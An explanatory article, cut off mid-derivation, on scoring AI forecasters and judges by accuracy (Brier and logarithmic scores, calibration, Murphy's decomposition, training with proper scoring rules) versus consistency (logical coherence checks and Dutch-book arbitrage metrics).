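# Rewarding accuracy versus rewarding consistency when evaluating AI forecasters and judges

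## What are accuracy and consistency, and why choose between them?

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and some software around it, that answers questions about the future with probabilities. An AI judge is a model that grades, ranks or chooses between answers, usually those of other models. Anyone who builds, trains or buys such a system needs to know how good it is, and can measure its accuracy or its consistency. Accuracy is how close the forecasts or verdicts come to what happened, or to a verified correct answer. Consistency is how well the system's answers agree with each other across related questions, rewordings, repeats of the same question, or time. Evaluators can score consistency before anyone knows the correct answers, which they can't do for accuracy, but a system with a perfect consistency score can still be wrong about nearly everything.

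### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, given as a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%). In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for bots in which one question was whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and forecasts on it can be scored. The Anthropic question resolved yes. Some questions never resolve, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the tournament's 327, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

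The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a bot gave 0.7 to the Anthropic question, its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the question resolved no, the score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 0.95 for something that doesn't happen scores 0.90, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A count of right and wrong calls would not, since it treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast alike. Squaring the error also means that a forecaster expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes.

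Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Crowds can be fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates of events but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

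But a forecaster can be well calibrated just by knowing the overall rate of yes answers. In the Metaculus tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. A bot that answered 33% every time would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which is most of what people want from a forecaster.

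An AI judge often has a simpler accuracy measure, the share of its verdicts that match a verified answer, such as a computer-checked proof or code that passes its tests. But people mostly want judges for cases that don't have a verified answer yet.

### Four things that go by the name of consistency

People use "consistency" for at least four properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

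One kind of consistency is giving logically compatible answers to related questions. A model that gives 60% to a party winning an election should give 40% to the party not winning it. The strict form of this is coherence, which means that a single probability distribution could have produced all the stated numbers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests language models on a less obvious rule, the law of total probability. Under this law, for example, the chance of a recession must equal the average of its chance if interest rates rise and its chance if they don't, weighted by how likely each case is. A model can break this rule even when each of its numbers looks reasonable.

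People also call a system consistent when it gives the same answer to a repeated or reworded question. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested both logical consistency, by checking models' probabilities against identities from probability theory, and repeatability, by having the models judge the same event several times. The models often violated the identities in ways that resembled human errors. Their repeated answers also varied in a human-like pattern, most for middling probabilities and less towards the extremes. Metaculus deals with such variation in its own bots by running the same prompt five times and submitting a combination of the five forecasts. For a judge, the typical test is to swap the order of two answers and check whether the verdict changes.

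Stability over time is similar, but news may arrive between one forecast and the next, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from the US central bank's September 2025 meeting. The firm's forecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut, while an AI system that the *Financial Times* had tested fell below 90% before rising again, and the bank did cut rates. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to pick a case in which staying steady worked. A forecaster who stays at 100% despite real evidence against the event will look much worse.

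Finally, a forecaster can agree with other forecasters, such as a crowd, a market or a panel of experts, rather than with itself. A bot that copies the market price on every question agrees perfectly with the market, but its forecasts on related questions won't add up if the market's prices don't. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in the model's prompt, which is close to copying.

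Copying can improve accuracy. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price they had been shown. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses, describes an attempt to use the crowd that went badly. Metaculus tuned a bot's prompt to bring its answers close to the crowd's. The tuned bot beat the untuned one when scored against the crowd's forecasts, but on live questions it earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the untuned version. Nobody has established why, though stale crowd forecasts in the tuning data are one possible explanation. Among pollsters, moving a published result towards what others have published is called herding.

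### Four forecasters and one rate decision

Suppose a central bank meets next month, and four forecasters each give one probability that it will cut its interest rate and another that it won't. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so each forecaster's two probabilities should add up to 1. The bank then cuts the rate.

| Forecaster | "Cut" | "No cut" | Sum | Brier score | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
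| Ana | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.040 | accurate and coherent |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.025 | accurate but incoherent |
| Carla | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.640 | coherent but wrong |
| Dan | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.650 | neither |

If a prize rewarded only coherence, Ana and Carla would tie for it, even though Carla got the decision backwards. Ben would win a prize for accuracy, although his first answer puts the chance of a cut at 90% and his second implies 80%. This contradiction is a real defect, because a client who has to plan around a single figure must guess which one to trust, but most clients would still prefer Ben to Carla.

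The example is slightly misleading, because we can't tell from one meeting whether Carla forecast badly or had bad luck. Events with a 20% chance do happen. Accuracy has to be judged over many questions, whereas a single pair of answers can be incoherent, as Ben's was before the bank met.

### Correspondence and coherence

Psychologists who study judgment drew this distinction long before anyone scored language models. They credit it to Kenneth Hammond, who used "correspondence" for how well judgments fit the world and "coherence" for how well they fit logic and probability theory. Research that compares weather forecasts with the actual weather is typical of the correspondence tradition. The best-known experiment in the coherence tradition is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's, from 1983, about a fictional woman called Linda. Most participants who read a sketch of Linda as a politically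 engaged philosophy graduate thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Their answer can't be checked against an outcome, since Linda is fictional, but it is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Hammond's "coherence" means only logical consistency. Giving the same answer twice is a weaker requirement, and agreeing with a crowd fits neither "coherence" nor "correspondence", his term for accuracy, unless the crowd is right.

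*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether language models ought to be coherent at all. It argues that logical coherence is a norm for people because people aim to represent a coherent world, whereas models learn from text that is generally incoherent. It adds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to believe something to degree 0.7. These are fair points about whether to call a model irrational, but they seem to matter less for evaluating a forecaster. People act on its forecasts, and forecasts that contradict each other cannot all be right about the world, whatever the model believes.

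### Near-ties at the top, and long waits

The choice between accuracy and consistency is pressing because accuracy scores don't separate good AI forecasters from bad ones quickly and by a wide margin. They used to separate them better. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in past forecasting tournaments) were still ahead of every model on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters.

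The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI at the top. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design of such systems as a frontier model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. The human baseline is the weakest part of the parity result. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them, and Good Judgment objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, unlike in their normal work.

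The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, has produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville, who has worked with one of the competing AI firms, likens such contests to exhibition matches. By September, an AI had won the Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

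The comparison with the fewest flaws is probably Metaculus' FutureEval series, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same live questions and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bot team by 0.26 points per question, with p = 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The points come from a logarithmic formula. If the professionals give 70% to something that then happens, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave it about 57%, and a 0.26-point deficit means they gave it 69.8%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

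Differences this small are very hard to measure. In the Spring 2026 round, the margin of error on 99 shared questions was about ±3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 0.26 points would take about 19,000 questions. Metaculus also could not clearly separate any of its top ten bots in that round.

Accuracy also takes time to measure. A new entry needs 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, even with questions the institute can settle soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, all of them near-term questions in a tournament about long-term risks to humanity. Some questions will never resolve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses conditional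 forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins the next election. If the party loses, the forecast can't be scored. Policymakers want conditional forecasts most, and the researchers Alexander spoke to think AI is still worse at them than top superforecasters are.

Developers can compute a consistency score for all of these questions on the day somebody asks them, and it still distinguishes the models. *Latent Coherence* found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models, and that a model's persistent incoherence on an item was a sign of error. A developer whose two forecasters tie on accuracy, and who must wait years for the important questions to resolve, would naturally be tempted to pick the more coherent one or to train for coherence directly. Picking the more coherent forecaster would have meant choosing the slightly less accurate one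 between Ana and Ben, and would have been a serious mistake between Carla and Ben.

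## How do proper scoring rules reward accuracy?

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its true belief. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their scores without predicting the weather better, and he designed the Brier score to prevent this. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather, so a forecaster may publish something other than what he thinks will occur.

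### Why an honest report is the best report

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports r. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't happen and the squared error is r². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster chooses only r, and r appears only in (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. An honest report therefore scores better in expectation than any other, which makes the rule strictly proper.

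Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". Under a squared-error score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.22 from reporting 0.8, and 0.30 from reporting 1.

Squaring the error may look like an arbitrary choice. The absolute distance between the report and the outcome seems more natural, but its expected value is

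p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

This is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end. The line slopes down when p is above 0.5, making 1 the best report, and slopes up when p is below 0.5, making 0 the best report. A forecaster who believes 0.7 now expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. An evaluator who scored forecasts this way would receive only zeros and ones, and would learn only which side of 50% each belief was on. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a similar warning about the linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability it gave to the actual outcome, calling it improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

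Scoring forecasters by how many calls they get right has a milder flaw. It treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike, so forecasters can't gain by lying but have no incentive to report their exact probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery classify this score as proper but not strictly proper.

All of this assumes that the forecaster is trying to maximize its expected score, which isn't true in a contest that pays only the winner.

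### The logarithmic score and confident misses

The main rival to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1952, in *Rational Decisions*, as a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. Written as a loss, so that lower is better, it is

log loss = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected loss of −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this loss with respect to r is zero only at r = p, where the loss is lowest, so the logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score in how heavily it penalizes a confident mistake.

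| Probability given to an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The worst possible Brier score on a yes-or-no question is 1, and a forecaster who wrongly says 99% already scores 0.98. Under the logarithmic score with natural logs, each extra nine in a wrong forecast, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 2.3 to the penalty, which has no upper limit.

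This matters most for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by less than 1% but the expected log loss by about 25%. Someone who cares whether a disaster has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand should probably prefer the logarithmic score. But under that score, a single report of 0% for something that happens gives an infinite loss, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Evaluators usually deal with this by setting a floor, such as treating everything below 0.001 as 0.001. The worst loss is then 6.9, but a forecaster no longer has any reason to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

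### The wider family of proper rules

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they share a geometry that the Brier score illustrates. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is an arch that rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0. The expected score for reporting r, plotted against the forecaster's belief, is the straight line that touches the arch at r and lies above it everywhere else. A forecaster with belief p therefore gets its lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting p. Any other arch that bends downward throughout gives another strictly proper rule.

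*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the history of this result. McCarthy characterized proper rules in general form in 1956 for questions with finitely many possible answers, and Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The term "proper" seems to come from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 journal article covers forecasts of almost any quantity and is now the standard reference.

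Gneiting and Raftery also restate a 1989 theorem of Schervish's that shows what the choice of rule means in practice. A proper score can be understood as adding up the losses from wrong decisions among many people who each use the forecast to decide whether to protect themselves against an event. Each person acts if the forecast is above their threshold, which might be 5% for someone whose protection is cheap and 80% for someone whose protection is expensive. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The true probability serves every one of these people best, so honesty is optimal whatever the weights are, but the weights determine how heavily each mistake is penalized.

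### What unstable answers cost

Language models often give different answers when someone repeats a question. The Brier score already penalizes this. Let p now be the probability that the available evidence supports, and suppose that a model's reports vary from one asking to the next, around a mean of m and with variance v. If the variation has nothing to do with the outcome, the expected Brier score is

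(m − p)² + v + p(1 − p)

The first term is bias squared, the second is noise, and the third is uncertainty that nobody with the same evidence could avoid. The formula follows from the earlier proof because the average of (r − p)² over many reports equals the squared distance between their mean and p, plus their variance.

If the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, a model that forecasts 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half is right on average, but its variance of 0.04 raises its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25 (lower is better). A model that always forecasts 0.9 also has an expected score of 0.25, because variance raises the score as much as an equal amount of squared bias. A model that always forecasts 0.2 has no variance, but its expected score is 0.46. Evaluators who want to penalize instability more heavily can add a separate penalty, but this may change which forecast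 scores best.

Noise is also the easiest of these errors to fix, because averaging k independent answers divides the variance by k. The average of five such answers from the model that wavers between 0.5 and 0.9 would have a variance of 0.008 and an expected score of 0.218. Averaging does not reduce bias, and it reduces noise less if the answers share the same mistake, which is likely when they come from one model reading one set of search results.

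### Murphy's three terms

Nobody can calculate that formula for a real question, because nobody knows p. What an evaluator has is a record of forecasts and outcomes. Allan Murphy showed how to take such a record apart in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability stated, so that all the 10% forecasts are together, all the 20% forecasts are together, and so on. Then

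Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²
resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)²
uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

N is the total number of forecasts, nₖ is the number in group k, Pₖ is the probability stated in that group, fₖ is the fraction of events in that group that happened, and ō is the fraction of all events that happened. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower figure is better despite the name. It does not measure whether a forecaster repeats its answers. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and is unrelated to a question "resolving". Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

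Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster says 80% on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days the forecaster says 10%, and it rains on 6. The 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 80% forecasts should have been 60%, so reliability is 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.060, and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. The Brier score is 0.016 − 0.060 + 0.210 = 0.166.

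In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gives a simpler way to understand these terms, as differences between two scores. Replacing every 80% in the record with 60% lowers the Brier score by 0.016, to 0.150, and that improvement is the reliability term. Saying 30% every day would score 0.210, and the 0.060 difference between that and 0.150 is the resolution term. Siegert notes that the same approach works for any proper score.

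Anyone with a long enough record of a forecaster's predictions and their outcomes can correct its calibration. Zhu and Ebert, who work on verifying weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always improve calibration but never resolution. The Brier score therefore understates how useful a forecaster with poor calibration and good resolution is, at least to someone willing to correct its forecasts.

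### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's terms don't separate noise from ignorance. A forecaster may have low resolution because it knows little, or because it knows a lot but adds random error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to distinguish the two and introduces it with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The expected Brier scores below follow from this set-up.

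| Forecaster | Reports | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | always 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Sees nothing, thinks heads has a 60% chance | always 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0 or 0.5 | 0.250 |

The last two forecasters give the same two answers equally often, so nobody could distinguish them by their reports alone. The one using information has the best score in the table, and the one reacting to noise has the worst. The forecaster who always says 0.25 is steadier than both and comes second.

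For real questions, the model assumes that an event happens if the sum of all the signals bearing on it, Z*, is above zero, and that a forecaster acts on its own reading of the signals, Z. Both follow normal distributions. The definitions are then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
information = covariance of Z with Z*
noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z with Z*

Noise here means any variation in the forecasts that doesn't track what happens, not only the variance between repeated answers. A language model that misreads an irrelevant news story the same way every time will look stable when someone repeats the question, but its forecasts will still be noisy.

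Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained people working alone. Less noise accounted for the largest part of the difference, 23.5% of the untrained group's score, while less bias accounted for 15.0% and more information for 8.1%. Short training in probability also helped mainly by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce bias. Eliminating noise would have cut the Brier score by about half across the groups they compared.

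These figures depend on the model. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that its noise term could include systematic errors that the model leaves out, although tests on simulated data made them doubt that this was a serious problem. The superforecasters were also chosen for finishing a tournament year in the top 2%, which a very noisy forecaster would be very unlikely to do.

### Proper rules as training rewards

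A developer can use the same proper scoring rule to grade a model and to train it. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents this way, distinguishes two errors. An agent may fail to find relevant information, or it may report a probability that the information it found doesn't support. The scoring rule directly addresses only the second error.

The guarantee also holds only on average. The right probability for rolling a six on a die is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, the best score goes to a forecaster who said 100%. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this harms training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one small model for being close to the correct answer. For another, Levy treated each correct answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded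 the model for being close to the draw. The first model ended up right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for correct formatting, reached about 67.5%, so training on the random draws worked no better than rewarding formatting alone.

When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they learned to answer 50% every time. Training them to match prices on the prediction market Polymarket worked better, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But both the reward and the test measured agreement with market prices, which are other people's forecasts, so the results are good evidence of accuracy only if the market is accurate.

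However, outcomes can work as a training signal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Satopää and Philip Tetlock, two of the researchers behind the bias-information-noise model, co-wrote the paper. The questions were about events 7 to 90 days ahead, such as whether the March 2026 report would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% over the year. The model was given only news from before the forecast date. It wrote eight answers to each training question, and training made the answers that scored above the average for the eight more likely.

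Many training programs also divide these differences by the spread of scores within the group. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it distorts a proper rule. Suppose an event has a 10% chance. A forecast below 10% scores slightly better the nine times out of ten that the event doesn't happen and much worse the one time it does. On average the loss outweighs the gains, so 10% is the best report. Dividing by the spread makes the large loss count about as much as each small gain, which favors forecasts that are too low. Levy did divide by the spread, and expressed regret about it in a note from October 2026. This probably doesn't explain the whole failure, since dividing should push forecasts towards the extremes and Levy's models went to 50%.

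Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of the model that differed only in the reward. Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), and two rules that weight some decision thresholds more than others. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The last three columns below show each component's estimated contribution to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score.

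| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | | | |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

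All five rewards improved the model. In the test set 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that baseline by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, more than twice as much. Bias was the largest component for every reward. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so a good part of what they learned may have been that most of the things people ask about don't happen.

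The Brier-trained and log-trained models have nearly the same accuracy, but the log-trained model seems to have reached it by becoming less noisy and the Brier-trained model by becoming better at using information. Turtel and colleagues argue that low noise is valuable to someone who acts on a single forecast, but that noise matters less and information more when someone can run the model several times and combine the answers. Consistent with this, taking the median of five answers to each question improved the Brier-trained model more (from 0.1648 to 0.1610) than the log-trained model (from 0.1653 to 0.1627), which had less noise to remove. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues had also found that simple averaging improved human forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

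The experiment can't establish which reward is best, because it used one base model and one set of questions, and most versions had only one training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic versions with three random seeds each, the order reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.1662 for the Brier reward and 0.1651 for the logarithmic one. Individual Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the original gap of 0.0005 was too small to be meaningful. The contrast between noise and information appeared again in the repeated runs, so it is the more credible finding, although nobody has yet tested it on another model. A developer who wants steadier individual forecasts could therefore try a logarithmic reward before adding a separate reward for consistency.

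## How can consistency be measured before the answers are known?

Unlike a proper scoring rule, a consistency check can be run before the outcomes are known. It tests whether a forecaster's answers to logically related questions satisfy a rule that the right answers must satisfy, such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this framework for systems that people can no longer grade directly. One of their test cases was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Nobody can say whether Leela is right to give a player a 68% chance of winning, but rotating the board in a way that leaves the game unchanged shouldn't change its evaluation. If the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong. In 200,000 comparisons of equivalent boards, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.05,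 on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20.2% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

The same researchers then asked language models about future events, such as whether women would hold over half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs.

### From one question to a score

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their procedure starts with ordinary forecasting questions. They took some from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, had a language model write others from news articles, and generated 1,000 more that resolve by the end of 2028.

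A language model then built related questions from these. For example, one original question was whether the United States would pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and another was whether Canada would implement a nationwide AI policy by then. The model combined them into a question about whether both would happen. To avoid strange combinations, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check.

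Another model call rejects sets of questions that don't have the intended relationship, because a badly written set makes a consistent forecaster look inconsistent. For example, if one question is whether a company will release a product by June, and its supposed opposite is whether the company will fail to release it by July, the two correct probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

Recent models seem to be good at writing these questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had Claude Opus 4.7 generate opposites, nested chains (such as winning an election by at least 1%, and by at least 5%) and sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. A second model rejected only 1 of 1,581 opposites, but 35 of 404 sets of outcomes. The researchers then read 50 approved examples of each type and found no mistakes. If 5.8% of the approved examples of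 a type were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the true share was below 5.8%.

The evaluator next asks the forecaster each question in a separate session, because a model that could see its earlier answer of 60% could subtract it from 100% to make its next answer consistent. Finally, the evaluator measures how far the answers are from satisfying the rule.

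Yuan and colleagues ran these steps on GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have summed to 1, but the sums were off by about 0.22 (root mean square). For sets of three or more outcomes, they were off by about 0.47. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, found far less inconsistency, with most models doing very well on mutually exclusive outcomes and logical chains. This is probably because its checks compare the listed outcomes of a single event, which a model can consider together.

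An evaluator can't tell from a failed check which answer to change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The true probabilities might be 50% and 40%, which would make both forecasts wrong, or 40% and 30%, which would make only the second wrong.

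### Ten rules for related forecasts

Paleka and colleagues used ten rules. In the table, F is the probability the forecaster states, and P, Q and R are events. The examples are forecasts of rain on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and each one breaks the rule beside it.

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 60% for rain on Saturday, 50% for no rain |
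| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 60% for "rain on Saturday", 70% for "Saturday will be wet" |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 30% for heavy rain on Saturday, 20% for any rain |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 60% Saturday, 50% Sunday, 80% at least one day, 40% both days |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 60% Saturday, 50% Sunday, 55% both days |
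| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) | 60% Saturday, 50% Sunday, 55% at least one day |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 60% Saturday, 20% Sunday only, 90% at least one day |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 60% Saturday, 50% Sunday if Saturday is wet, 40% both days |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | 60% Saturday, 50% Sunday if Saturday is wet, 50% Monday if both are wet, 25% all three |
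| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 60% Saturday; Sunday is 70% if Saturday is wet and 20% if dry; 40% Sunday |

The last rule is the law of total probability. In the example, the first three numbers imply a 50% chance of rain on Sunday (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), but the forecaster says 40%.

Some rules are easier to satisfy than others. The Consequence, And and Or rules only set limits on the probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday and 50% on Sunday can give any probability from 10% to 50% for rain on both days. The AndOr rule requires an exact equality between four probabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the And rule by more than a small tolerance on 24% of the sets built from forecasting-site questions, and the AndOr rule on 65%. An evaluator who reports one overall failure rate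 should therefore say how many sets of each kind it includes.

### Turning a broken rule into a profit

Fluri and colleagues invented a separate measure for each of their rules, which made it hard to add up or compare violations across rules. Paleka and colleagues wanted a single unit for all ten of their own rules, so they based it on betting.

A probability can be treated as a price, so if a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens should cost $0.60. If the forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, a bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each, collect $1.10, and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book.

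The $0.10 profit isn't yet a usable measure, because it depends on how many tickets the bettor sells. A bettor who sells a thousand of each kind makes $100 from the same inconsistency. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) avoids this problem by recording only whether a Dutch book exists, but that doesn't distinguish a forecaster whose probabilities sum to 1.001 from one whose probabilities sum to 1.5. To measure the size of an inconsistency, an evaluator has to limit the bets.

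Paleka and colleagues limited them with a logarithmic market maker, an automatic trader that changes its price as people bet. The price starts at the forecaster's probability. A bettor who moves it from r to p gains ln p − ln r if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Either amount may be negative. The logarithmic score uses the same quantities, so the bettor's profit is the amount by which the new probabilities beat the forecaster's on log loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee, which is the most log loss someone could be certain of removing from the forecasts without knowing anything about the events.

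For a pair of opposites, let a be the forecaster's probability for the event and b its probability for the event not happening. The bettor moves the prices to p and 1 − p, and makes

2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the event happens
2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if it doesn't

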